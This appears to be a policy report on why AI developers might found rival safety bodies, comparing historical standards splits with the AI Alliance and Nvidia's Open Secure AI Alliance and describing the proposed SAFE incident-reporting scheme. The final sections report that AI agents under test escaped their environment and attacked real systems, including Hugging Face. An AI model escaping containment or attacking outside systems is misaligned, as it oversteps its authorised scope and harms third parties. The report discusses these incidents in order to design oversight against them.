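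The theorists disagree most clearly about how often anyone creates a new institution. Jupille and colleagues call it rare, while Morse and Keohane find contested multilateralism "remarkably common". Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Morse and Keohane also count moves to existing institutions and loose informal networks. They describe their work as complementary to Jupille and colleagues' and reinterpret some of the same cases. They say they offer no explanatory theory or systematic test. A challenge took place in all of their examples, so we cannot tell from these how many dissatisfied coalitions gave up.

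A research group at the Center for Advanced Studies in Munich objects instead that Lipscy and others assume challengers always bargain with power, by threatening to go elsewhere (CAS 2020). The group argues that some use rhetorical coercion, making arguments that would be embarrassing for an institution to reject, and that a credible outside option matters less to them. This approach could suit a small AI developer. If its models were capable enough, it could point to the Forum's deliberately broad definition of a frontier model and publicly ask why it was still not a member.

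### How many members a new body needs

The third and fourth premises depend on each other because the number of companies that join determines what each gains and pays. The following illustration is the report's own, and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose each member gains 1 unit a year from every other member, mainly through warnings it would not otherwise have received. Running the body costs 60 units a year, which the members split equally. With n members, each gains a net (n − 1) − 60/n units a year. This has the same form as Buchanan's formula, but leaves out crowding.

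The body needs at least nine members to be worth having. With eight, each gains 7 units from the others and pays 7.5, for a loss of 0.5. With nine, each gains 8 and pays about 6.7. A company that joins expecting eight partners and finds only four loses 8 units in the first year. Nine companies could all want the body and still never form it, because each is waiting for the others to commit.

A sponsor makes it easier to start. If one member contributes 48 of the 60 units and all members, including the sponsor, split the remaining 12, an ordinary member's net gain is (n − 1) − 12/n. This is zero with four members and positive with five or more. The sponsor's net gain is 48 units lower.

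| Members | Each member, costs split equally | Ordinary member, with a sponsor | The sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12 | 0 | −48 |
| 8 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −42.5 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 6.7 | −41.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | −38 |
| 50 | 47.8 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

The sponsor does not make a net gain until the body has 50 members, and there may not be 50 frontier developers in the world. In a smaller body, it needs another gain, such as sales or political influence, worth at least 48 units with four members and about 41 with nine. A sponsored body of four also costs 60 units to produce 12 units of benefit. Its existence would suggest that the sponsor wanted something, but it would be poor evidence that the industry needed a second body.

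Now suppose the established body offers to admit these companies, and membership there is worth a net 6 units. Ordinary members of a sponsored body would leave if it had eight members, since they would get 5.5 each, but would stay if it had nine, since they would get 6.7. A body of nine would still be precarious, because if one company went bankrupt the rest would have reason to leave, and each departure would make staying less attractive. A body without a sponsor would need thirteen members to beat the offer, since at twelve each would get exactly 6.

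If companies can belong to both bodies, a company in the sponsored body of eight could accept the offer, keep its existing membership and gain 11.5 in total. The parallel body would then only have to be worth more than its own fee, which takes five members, rather than more than the established body. But 11.5 is too high if the same companies belong to both bodies, because receiving the same warning twice adds nothing.

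The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every member contributes equally. In practice, a laboratory with a large security team might find many attacks and one with a small team almost none. Four strong members could then find more attacks than nine weak ones, and the outsiders that most needed a channel would be the least attractive partners for one another.

### What sponsors gain

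In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) called a group "privileged" if at least one member gained so much from a shared good that it would provide the good even if it had to bear the whole cost. Without such a member, each company may hope that the others will pay, and a large group may end up without the good. The sponsor in the example gains too little from safety alone to make its group privileged, but a large enough gain from something other than safety would change that.

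Unequal fees also fit Buchanan's purpose. According to the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article *Retrospectives*, he invented clubs partly so that each person could pay exactly what he wanted for a shared good. On that view, a sponsor that pays four-fifths of the bill is a member that values the body more than the others do.

Three of Morse and Keohane's cases had something like a sponsor:

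- Germany led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2009, with particular support from Denmark and Spain. It thought that the International Energy Agency, set up in response to the 1970s oil shock, was too attached to fossil fuels.
- The United States started the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. A year earlier a Spanish warship had stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, and had to let it go because there was no lawful basis for seizing the cargo.
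- The Gates Foundation backed GAVI.

All three founders cared about something larger than membership, whether renewable energy, national security or vaccines for poor countries. Nvidia could have a similar motive, but a commercial one, because it sells chips to many developers. Morse and Keohane do not break down who paid for each body, so their cases are stronger evidence for the importance of leaders than for the importance of subsidies.

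These bodies grew well beyond their founders. IRENA began with 75 signatories and had well over 100 by January 2013. They included the United States, which had strongly resisted IRENA's creation, and all but two of the other members of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA seems to have become more positive about renewable energy in response. The American initiative grew from 11 countries to more than 100. Governments could join either new body without leaving the old arrangement, which must have made joining easier.

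The United States is the closest of the three to an outsider. The rules that frustrated it came from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Senate had never ratified, so it was in a weak position to ask for amendments. It also did not want to wreck a convention that helped its navy operate around the world. Instead, it signed agreements with individual countries that made it easier to board their ships. An AI developer might likewise want to change one practice while relying on the rest of an established body's work.

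A sponsor's help has drawbacks for the other members. Morse and Keohane observe that founders can keep a new institution friendly by admitting only like-minded members, setting up informal channels of control or arranging the voting in their favour. Companies that left one body because their competitors ran it could end up in another run by a single competitor. They might also be unable to keep the new body going without that sponsor. If the sponsor in the example left a body of nine, the eight remaining members would have to cover all 60 units, and each would lose money.

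### Motives the example leaves out

Companies also care about status, which the example leaves out. Lipscy gives prestige as an important reason why governments fight over seats and votes, and his book opens with a case where it seems to have outweighed everything else. In 1926 the League of Nations planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council, and Brazil wanted one too. The League offered a compromise that would have let Brazil stay on the Council for as long as the Assembly kept electing it. Brazil refused, left the League and never came back. A developer that sees itself as a leading laboratory might react similarly to an offer of observer status at the Forum, even if observers received every warning that members do. Starting its own body would give it the status of a founder, which it could not get by joining the Forum later.

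Influence over future regulation may matter more than any number of warnings, because a voluntary standard that a company helps write could become part of a later law. Lipscy reports a similar concern among Japanese diplomats, who regretted lacking a permanent seat on the UN Security Council because they were kept out of internal discussions and could not shape the agenda on resolutions about North Korea.

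The Proliferation Security Initiative suggests that a parallel body can shape official rules, though perhaps less than its founders hope. Within months of its launch, President Bush cited the initiative at the UN while calling for a new resolution on proliferation. The Security Council passed one in April 2004. At China's insistence, it did not mention interdiction, the stopping of suspect shipments, which the initiative existed to promote. It did call on states to cooperate against illicit trafficking, which moved the official position closer to the American one. An AI developer that wants to shape official rules has to act before they settle, so it might found a body with three or four members even if the calculation above counts against founding one that small.

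Distrust may also keep outsiders away. A company that reports a serious incident to the Forum tells its competitors where its safeguards failed, and perhaps something about an unreleased product. They could use the information to win customers or to argue for rules that would hurt the company. No outsider is on record as giving this reason for staying away, but the worry is common in industries where competitors share security data. If distrust halves the value of each fellow member in the example, from 1 unit to 0.5, a body without a sponsor needs twelve members instead of nine.

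Distrust of competitors is also a weak reason to found a new body, because the other founders will usually be competitors too. It favours a new body only if the outsider trusts the other founders more than the Forum's members, perhaps because they sell different products, or if someone outside the industry holds the reports and removes the names before passing them on. The Forum could use such an intermediary just as easily.

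## Four earlier cases in computing, wireless and forestry

Businesses in other industries founded rivals to established bodies before AI developers did. Computer makers started the Open Software Foundation (OSF) in 1988, and forest owners started the certification scheme now called PEFC in 1999. Browser makers started WHATWG in 2004, and the SparkLink alliance formed in China in 2020 around Huawei's wireless technology. None of the four cases has a known record of a refused application, although popular accounts often describe such founders as shut out. The founders were outside the established bodies in four different senses, and in two cases they had taken part until shortly before they left.

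### Unix and the Open Software Foundation

Unix is an operating system that AT&T owned and licensed to other computer makers. In the 1980s it became the centre of a movement for "open systems", in which one maker's programs and equipment would work with another's machines. Until then, most makers had sold systems that worked only with their own products. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, explains why selling such closed systems was so profitable.

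Suppose a computer costs 100 to supply, and its buyer will later want a second disk drive that costs 20 to supply and is worth 50 to the buyer. If no other company's drive fits, the seller can charge 50 and make 30. Sellers who foresee this profit will compete for the first sale and may cut the price of the computer to 70, making up the loss on the drive. With common interfaces, other companies can sell a drive that fits, and the later profit disappears. Whoever controls the interfaces therefore strongly influences who makes money. Unix machines made up 10% of the American market by value in 1987, and forecasters expected them to reach 20% by 1991.

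AT&T and Sun Microsystems, a young maker of powerful desktop computers called workstations, then agreed to merge AT&T's version of Unix with the version from the University of California, Berkeley, that Sun used. The Open Group, which now maintains the Unix standard, dates the agreement to 1987, while Saloner dates it to early 1988. According to Frey's *UNIX VS. UNIX*, Sun also agreed to let AT&T buy up to 20 per cent of the company.

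AT&T and Sun had a partnership rather than an industry body, so there was no membership to refuse other makers. Those makers could still license Unix, but they had no part in designing the next version. They feared that AT&T and Sun would know the new interfaces first and bring products to market while everyone else was catching up. This is closest to exclusion through lack of an invitation, and it came from a supplier that was also a competitor.

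DEC, one of the largest computer makers, responded by hosting semi-secret meetings with Hewlett-Packard, IBM and three European companies (Salus, 2015). On 17 May 1988, these six and Apollo announced the Open Software Foundation (OSF). Sommerfeld (1988) typed out their press release for a mailing list in *Open Software Foundation*. In it, the companies promised a complete software environment with a new operating system, a "vendor-neutral decision process" and early access to specifications for all members. The operating system would be based on IBM's version of Unix.

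The OSF combined open membership with concentrated control. According to the press release, membership was "open to anyone", and Saloner gives the annual fee as $25,000, or $5,000 for a non-profit organisation. Members could contribute ideas and review specifications. Each sponsor, however, committed $4.5 million a year, 180 times the ordinary membership fee, for three years and was entitled to a seat on the board, where sponsors held 75% of the places. Seven sponsors at that rate come to $94.5 million, consistent with the "in excess of $90 million" in the press release, and the total rose to $121.5 million when Hitachi and Philips joined. The OSF helped to pay for Saloner's research, which is a reason to be cautious about his opinions of it, but less so about figures that match the OSF's own.

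On the day of the launch, AT&T (1988) welcomed the acceptance of open systems by "several computer industry giants that base their businesses on closed, proprietary systems", and said it was committed to a single Unix standard. It held talks with the OSF about combining their efforts, but on 18 October ten companies, including Sun, Fujitsu, Unisys and Olivetti, formed an alliance around AT&T's version. This alliance became Unix International. AT&T still owned Unix and kept its development and licensing in a software division of its own. A later attempt to form a single organisation also failed after five months of negotiation, according to WatersTechnology's *UNIX Standard Eludes OSF, Unix Int'l Groups*.

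*Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, a 1995 paper by Robert Axelrod and four co-authors, tried to explain which companies joined which camp. In Buchanan's clubs the only drawback of more members is crowding, but in Axelrod's model it also matters who the other members are. A company gains from the size of its alliance but loses from having rivals in it, especially close rivals that sell similar machines. An arrangement is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no single company would do better by switching sides. The paper applied this model to nine computer companies choosing between the two Unix alliances in 1988, and the stable arrangement that fitted best put all but one of them in the alliance they actually joined.

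Random guessing would rarely do so well, because nine companies can be divided between two camps in 256 ways, ignoring which camp is which, and only ten of these have at most one company out of place. However, a model like this can have several stable arrangements, so it has more than one chance of a match, and the researchers already knew the real line-up. The study is decent evidence that companies avoid sharing an alliance with their closest competitors. It takes the two alliances as given, so it cannot explain why anyone founded the second.

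The split ended in stages. In March 1993 six companies, including IBM from one camp and Sun from the other, announced a common software environment, citing increased customer demand for consistent technologies (HP, IBM, SCO, SunSoft, Univel and USL, *Unix Leaders Announce Common Open Software Environment*, 1993). Unix International then closed. On 23 March 1994 fourteen companies from both camps backed a reorganised OSF. According to two announcements posted online by Goldschneider (*OSF Announces Reorganization/New Sponsors*, 1994), OSF kept its name and basic structure but gave up much of its old way of working. Companies would now pay for individual projects, and outside contractors would do the engineering.

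The merger was only partly a victory for the OSF, which outlived Unix International as an organisation but saw its rival's technology do better in the market. Tech Monitor had credited Unix International with establishing AT&T's System V.4 as a market standard. Tech Monitor's *Sun buys paid-up Unix source code licence from Novell for $82.5m* (1994) also reported that the plan for the new OSF came largely from Sun, whose partnership with AT&T had provoked the OSF's creation. In 1996 the OSF combined with X/Open, a standards group that European makers had founded in 1984, to form The Open Group, according to Indiana University's *What are the Open Group, X/Open, and OSF?*.

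### Browser makers and WHATWG

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintained HTML, the language of web pages. By 2004 it had put much of its effort into newer languages, such as XHTML for pages and XForms for online forms, which did not simply extend the old ones. The browser makers Opera Software and the Mozilla Foundation wanted to improve HTML step by step so that existing pages would keep working. Backward compatibility was the first of the seven principles in their proposal, which O'Reilly reprints.

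They presented the proposal at a W3C workshop in San Jose on 1 and 2 June 2004, attended by about 60 people. Ian Hickson of Opera polled the audience on whether the W3C should extend HTML, the layout language CSS, and the DOM, the interface through which a program changes a page. The summary from W3C (2004) records 8 votes in favour and 11 against. A narrower version that left out the DOM got 8 votes in favour and 14 against. The audience also voted 19 to 0 for a specification that combined existing W3C languages, mainly for mobile devices, and 23 to 2 for a group to study what web applications needed.

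The founders of WHATWG therefore took part in the workshop and lost the argument. "Outvoted" slightly overstates this, because the votes were straw polls whose results the W3C described as not binding. They were also not a ballot of W3C members, since the invitation opened the workshop to any member of the public whose position paper the organisers accepted (Dean, 2004, *W3C Workshop on Web Applications and Compound Documents*). The practical obstacle was the W3C's later decision not to put any resources into the proposal at that point.

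Hickson thought the wrong people had been voting. In remarks preserved in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, he wrote that all the browser makers present favoured some variant of the proposal but "were easily out-numbered by the non-browser members". He was on the losing side, so his account is partisan. If it is right, the majority rejected the approach preferred by the companies that could carry it out. Brendan Eich of Mozilla made a related point, calling a new web built on XHTML, XForms and similar languages a dream that would not come true however many trial versions people wrote.

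The new group appeared almost at once. By 10 June, Isolani's *WHAT about Internet Explorer?* (2004) was reporting on the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, or WHATWG, led by Opera and Mozilla. It could start quickly because it already had a specification to work on. BitWorking's *3270 Redux* (2004) describes Hickson and a large group of contributors writing Web Forms 2.0 outside any standards organisation, partly in reaction to XForms. The lost poll better explains why the browser makers formed a group than why they were doing the work. They had not settled on a permanent break, since Hickson wondered aloud after the workshop whether they should develop their ideas in public and submit them to the W3C or another standards body later.

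WHATWG had little of the OSF's formal structure. It charged no fee, and anyone could join its public mailing list and comment on drafts. An editor, for many years Hickson, decided what went into the text, and a small invited group, drawn mainly from the browser makers, could overrule or replace the editor. As at the OSF, very few people had the final say, but their control came from making browsers rather than from paying sponsors' fees.

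In 2007 the W3C resumed work on HTML, taking WHATWG's text as its starting point. The two organisations cooperated at first but later published separate versions that differed in places. On 28 May 2019 they agreed that WHATWG's continuously updated text would be the single standard for HTML and the DOM. The W3C stopped publishing its own versions but kept a role in reviewing WHATWG's work and endorsing snapshots of it. The side that lost the 2004 poll had become the authority on its subject. Its hold over browsers was probably decisive, because a web standard has no practical effect if browsers ignore it.

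### Huawei and the SparkLink Alliance

Of the four, only Huawei had its access disrupted by an outside law. In May 2019 the US government put the company on its Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to export certain goods and technology to it. Technical bodies then had to work out whether ordinary cooperation with Huawei's engineers counted as an export. All About Industries says that Huawei temporarily lost access to the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth standards bodies. TechSpot says that numerous industry groups, including the one responsible for Bluetooth, ejected Huawei and later readmitted it. TechSpot dates this to 2018, which is too early if the Entity List was the cause.

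Several bodies that Huawei belonged to restricted it under legal pressure, most of them briefly, and it was back in the main ones by the middle of 2019. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, suspended Huawei's participation in May 2019 and restored it within weeks. The IEEE, the engineering association whose committees write the technical standard behind Wi-Fi, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals but still let them take part in standards work. It lifted the ban within days, after the US Department of Commerce clarified the rules.

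The SparkLink Alliance began on 22 September 2020, according to slides by Schmitting. It promotes NearLink, a short-range wireless technology that Huawei developed to do the work of both Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. The alliance looks more like a national industry project than a group of rejected companies. Its president, Zhang Xiaogang, is a former president of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and its chief supervisor is an official of the China Communications Standards Association. SESEC's *China Develops Domestic Short-Range Wireless Communication Standards* lists members including Huawei, China Mobile, government-linked standards bodies and research institutes.

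The alliance has grown quickly. Hsiao counted over 300 member companies, mostly based in China, and SESEC reported nearly 1,000 member companies and organisations in March 2024, when the alliance released 21 standards for the second version of its technology. It registered as an international association in June 2023, according to ABI Research's *As the Short-Range Wireless Evolution Continues, What Role Does SparkLink/NearLink Have*. Large membership is weak evidence of influence, since a company can join to monitor a technology without using it, and TechSpot knew of only one application on sale in the United States.

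Both All About Industries and TechSpot link NearLink to Huawei's troubles with the established bodies. The link is plausible. All About Industries dates Huawei's development of the technology to 2019, the year of the restrictions, and TechSpot says that Huawei started its alternatives before it regained access to those bodies. Huawei had also just learned that a foreign government could interrupt its access to Bluetooth, which gave it an obvious reason to want a substitute.

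Exclusion is a weaker explanation for the founding of the alliance, which opened about sixteen months after the Entity List decision, when Huawei had been back in the main bodies for over a year. If exclusion had been the main cause, Huawei's return should have removed much of the reason for a rival body. Other pressures had grown by then. In May and August 2020, the United States tightened its controls on chips made for Huawei. Hsiao reads NearLink as a sign of China's wish for self-reliance, a motive that would have applied even if no wireless body had ever restricted the company.

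Huawei also had technical and commercial reasons. When it introduced NearLink to developers in 2023, it claimed, according to Hsiao, that the technology could connect ten times as many devices as Wi-Fi 6 and use less than half the power of Bluetooth. A company that believed this would want to sell the technology even if it had no dispute with anyone. The alliance also did not cut itself off from the older bodies. SparkLink Alliance's *Wireless Short-Range Communication Technology and Standardization Forum Held During IEEE SA Conference* advertises an event held alongside a conference of the IEEE's standards arm.

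The 2019 restrictions therefore probably sped up Huawei's work on a substitute, and fear that they could return probably helped recruit other Chinese companies. The restrictions alone were probably not enough to produce the alliance, and Chinese industrial policy might have produced something like it without them. Minutes or correspondence from 2019 and 2020 about the alliance's purpose could settle the matter.

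### Forest owners and PEFC

Forest owners use certificates to tell buyers of wood and paper that they manage their forests responsibly. The established certification body is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which began in 1993 with the conservation group WWF in a leading role. Gulbrandsen (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Non-State Governance Schemes*, writes that it arose because governments failed to agree on a forest convention for the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro and the International Tropical Timber Organisation refused to act on eco-labels. National groups turn the FSC's ten global principles into detailed rules, and environmental, economic and social interests have equal standing in the process.

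Many European forests belong to families with small holdings. According to Gulbrandsen, most of these owners disliked the Forest Stewardship Council because they thought campaign groups dominated it, its standards were too strict, and adapting to them would cost too much. They also wanted group certification, in which many small owners share one certificate and one set of audits.

According to PEFC (2019), millions of small owners "were shut out, unable to afford a certification that was not created for them". A document that takes PEFC's side, on the website of the Parliament of New South Wales, includes a calculation that Finland alone would have needed 350,000 separate certificates. Forest Trends (2005) agrees that a global scheme like the FSC's was not originally designed for small enterprises. By contrast, Bulkan (2020), in *Smallholder Forestry in the FSC System*, writes that the FSC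 has aimed to certify smallholders since 1993, and that those in richer countries can generally meet the costs because of demand for certified timber. But the FSC had by then introduced group certificates and simpler rules for small forests, so Bulkan's point about costs does not show that owners in the 1990s could afford to join. The FSC could also have aimed to include small owners while its rules kept many of them out at first.

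In Sweden, small forest owners took part in the process, and cost was only part of the dispute. The Swedish FSC working group, which started in 1996, included environmental groups, large forest companies, the associations of small owners and the Sámi, an indigenous people who herd reindeer in the north. The Sámi wanted protection for grazing on private forest land. Their demands mainly affected small owners in northern Sweden, so the large companies did not oppose them, which left the small owners isolated. The owners' associations were divided but eventually left together. Bangor Daily News reports that Greenpeace also left, and that the participants had agreed at the outset that any group unable to accept the outcome would drop out. The remaining members agreed on a standard by the end of 1997.

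The Norwegian forest owners' federation and the paper company Norske Skog began their own project in 1995 to write national standards, and invited environmental groups to take part. In 1997 a project committee looked at several kinds of certification, including the FSC's. Gulbrandsen thinks that whoever sets the agenda first strongly influences the result, and that a business-led rival becomes more likely when industry sets it first. According to PEFC, work on a national scheme had also begun in Finland by the mid-1990s. The international body gave these owners a way to win recognition for national schemes they were already building.

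Organisations of forest owners from twelve countries founded PEFC in Paris on 30 June 1999 as Pan European Forest Certification. IFCC's *Do you know how PEFC is governed?* lists the countries, which include Sweden, Norway and Finland, and explains that independent national organisations develop and run their own schemes. PEFC assesses each scheme against common requirements and endorses those that pass, so their products can carry an internationally recognised label. National owners therefore have much more influence over the rules than they would in a working group where economic interests are one of three parties. PEFC initially based its requirements on criteria that European governments had already agreed, so a body run by landowners could cite some public authority for its rules.

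PEFC endorsed its first five national schemes in 2000, and Australia's and Chile's in 2004. PEFC's *History* says it then changed its name to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, though Gulbrandsen dates the change to 2003. The certified area reached 100 million hectares in 2005, 200 million in 2008 and 300 million in 2016, and PEFC now calls itself the largest forest certification system in the world. These are its own figures, but Gulbrandsen confirms that by 2005 schemes led by industry and landowners covered more land than the FSC in both Europe and North America. Area measures adoption, and he thought too little was known about how either kind of scheme affected forests.

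The FSC meanwhile introduced group certification and simpler standards for small forests. Forest Trends attributes these changes to the problems of small producers and does not mention competition from PEFC, so it would be wrong to assume that competition forced them. Neither scheme has absorbed the other. In 2025 the Swedish company SCA left the FSC, removing nearly 20% of the country's FSC-certified forest from the scheme, according to *Swedish Forest Company SCA's Exit from FSC Certification* (2025), a press release from the campaign group WILD.org, which warned that other companies might follow.

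### Common features and missing cases

The founders in all four cases controlled something their standard needed in order to be used. The computer makers and browser makers decided what their products would support, Huawei could put NearLink in its own phones, and the forest owners held the land. The founders also built on existing work, such as IBM's version of Unix, the Web Forms draft, Huawei's technology, and the Finnish and Norwegian national schemes. A comparable AI developer would already have tests, safeguards or many users when it started a rival safety body. A developer with only a grievance would be in a weaker position than any of these founders.

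The rivals in computing probably came back together because their customers needed compatibility. A program written for one version of Unix might not run on another, and a web page might fail in one browser, so customers had reason to complain about having two standards. PEFC-certified wood works as well in a house as FSC-certified wood, and both schemes have survived. AI safety is closer to forestry in this respect. A model tested under one body's rules works as well for its users as one tested under another's, so customers may put little pressure on two safety bodies to agree.

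These four cases don't show how likely a new body is to succeed. They are well known because the bodies became large or influential, and groups that wrote a charter and then fell apart rarely leave histories. If forty groups with a working draft had founded rival bodies and four had succeeded, the success rate would be 10%. If only five had tried and four had succeeded, it would be 80%. The four successes would look the same either way. Unix International is a partial exception because it closed after about five years, but it was hardly a typical failure, since some of the largest computer companies backed it.

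These cases also leave out outsiders that never tried to found a body, as Morse and Keohane's examples did. Sweden offers a small comparison between participants that left and those that stayed. Large forest companies and small owners sat in the same working group and faced the same draft standard, but only the owners left. The most visible difference is that the demands about reindeer fell mainly on the owners, which suggests looking at how unevenly a body's rules burden its members, as well as at whom it keeps out. However, this is one group in one country, and the companies also differed from the owners in size, customers and exposure to environmental campaigns. A stronger test would start from a complete list of firms that an established body had refused, restricted or outvoted, and count how many went on to found another body.

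## The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance

AI developers outside the Frontier Model Forum have twice since 2023 founded large organisations that do some of the same work. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, five months after the Forum was announced. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with several dozen partners, including Microsoft, a founder of the Forum. Both alliances favour openly published models and include many organisations that have never trained a frontier model.

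### IBM and Meta's AI Alliance

The AI Alliance began with more than 50 members, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, the software company Oracle, and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download models. The members also included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, and many universities and research institutes, such as Yale, Imperial College London and CERN. None of the Forum's four founders took part.

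IBM and Meta announced that members of the AI Alliance would develop benchmarks and evaluation standards, build open models, support a wider range of AI chips, produce teaching materials and inform policymakers. Only the work on evaluation clearly overlapped with the Forum's. The founders intended a continuing organisation, with working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee. Its safety work has mostly consisted of optional guidance and tools for developers, and it has no known equivalent of the Forum's confidential channel for warnings.

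Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, five months after launching the AI Alliance, so founding a parallel body does not prevent a developer from joining the established one later. The Forum's published criteria do not require members to leave other organisations. The public evidence does not show that the AI Alliance got Meta admitted. Amazon joined at the same time without having founded a rival, and the Forum said that both companies had met the same conditions. If Meta had used the AI Alliance as leverage, there might be signs of bargaining, such as an earlier refusal or a change in the Forum's rules that suited open-weight developers, but neither is publicly known.

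Meta also had a reason to join each body. The Forum gave it a say in how the leading developers handle catastrophic risks, while the AI Alliance promoted the open models Meta was then releasing. The two bodies complemented each other more than they competed, unlike the rival Unix camps of 1988.

### Nvidia's partners and the missing laboratories

The Open Secure AI Alliance followed a security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and Nvidia announced the alliance six days later.

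Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* bases much of its case for the alliance on Hugging Face's response to the intrusion. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the intruders' activity, but closed commercial tools blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia concluded that defenders need powerful models that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves.

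The episode is good evidence that a defender may urgently need a model whose safeguards it can control. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a closed developer could instead give verified defenders a version that refuses less.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) listed 37 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance on launch day, including the foundation itself. Some, such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Others, such as Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI), develop models. Capital One, a bank, and DoorDash, a delivery company, are mainly users of AI. The list included several founding members of the AI Alliance, among them IBM, Hugging Face and Red Hat, but not Meta.

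Accounts of the founding membership differ slightly. For example, StorageReview counts Mistral among the founders, but the Linux Foundation's list omits it. Nvidia's own list doesn't reliably show who the founders were, because Nvidia has since added later members and calls everyone on it "inaugural partners". The list includes Amazon, which joined on 4 August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, over three times as many as a week earlier.

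On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the foundation said the change would help competing companies collaborate. It now vets applicants, and membership has continued to grow. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, announced that it had joined on 19 October.

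Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still not members in October, according to Tech.eu, which cited the alliance's website. But Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, is a member, and Nvidia lists Wiz's tool for finding software flaws among members' contributions.

The reasons for these absences are mostly unknown. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, wrote at the launch that it was not clear why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed out. The Stack later wrote that Nvidia had failed to convince OpenAI and Anthropic to join. If that is right, the two companies chose not to join rather than being excluded.

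Anthropic is the only one of the four whose absence has a reported reason. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* attributes it to chief executive Dario Amodei's concern about the abuse of open-weight models. Amodei did express that concern in Anthropic's statement on open weights, but he was answering an open letter about such models and did not mention the alliance. The Stack may have inferred the connection, which is plausible, though a company could share Amodei's concern and still want to help secure the open models that others release.

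Tech.eu asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, why OpenAI was not a member. He replied that several big companies had not joined and that the Linux Foundation had a long queue of applicants to vet. He did not say that OpenAI was in the queue, so his answer is not evidence that the alliance has delayed or refused OpenAI's membership.

### How SAFE would handle an incident

The alliance's most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act with limited supervision. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members drafted the proposal. The Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August and explained its purpose in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

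Suppose a member tests an agent in a supposedly sealed copy of a company's network. Because of a configuration error, the agent reaches a real supplier's database and copies customer records. Most of the following steps come from Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

1. The member recognises that it must report the event. Members would report any case in which an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised, as well as certain near misses. It makes no difference that the agent or its operator thought the database was simulated.
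2. The member preserves the evidence, including the prompts, a record of the agent's actions, the tools it called, and the permissions and credentials it held.
3. It notifies the supplier as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
4. It sends SAFE a confidential initial report within four business days. If the clock starts on a Monday, the report is due on Friday.
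5. SAFE reviews the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the test environment and the people who ran it. The reviewers would also ask whether an outside partner had undermined a control that the member relied on. In this example, the supplier of the test environment might have left a network connection open.
6. Within 30 days the member publishes a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow. Within 90 days it provides an update on its repairs.
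7. SAFE looks for the same failure in other incidents and recommends controls. Campus Technology gives several examples for agents that reach real systems by accident, such as blocking outgoing network connections by default, listing the only targets an agent may contact, and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is unclear.

It is still undecided who the reviewers will be. In its summary, the Linux Foundation calls for independent governance by people from across the industry, with no single vendor controlling the findings, but does not specify a staff or budget. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control.

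Nvidia and the Linux Foundation compare SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, could serve as the flight recorder. His analogy combines two separate aviation institutions. NASA's system relies on people's own accounts, mostly of events that did not end in an accident, while another agency investigates accidents and reads the flight recorders.

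The aviation system also gives people a reason to report. A pilot who tells NASA about an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. SAFE has no such safe harbour, Axios notes. A frank report, filed four days after an incident, could later help someone sue the company, so its lawyers may want to disclose as little as possible. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been very little pushback. However, he spoke within about two weeks of the alliance's launch, and a company can welcome a draft without committing to follow it.

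SAFE also would not bind the developers whose incidents prompted it. OpenAI is not a member, and neither is Anthropic, which disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during misconfigured tests. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, is a member and could have reported it. But OpenAI held much of the evidence that SAFE's reviewers would want, such as the agents' prompts and the test's configuration. Cybersecurity Dive questions how much influence the guidelines will have without the two companies.

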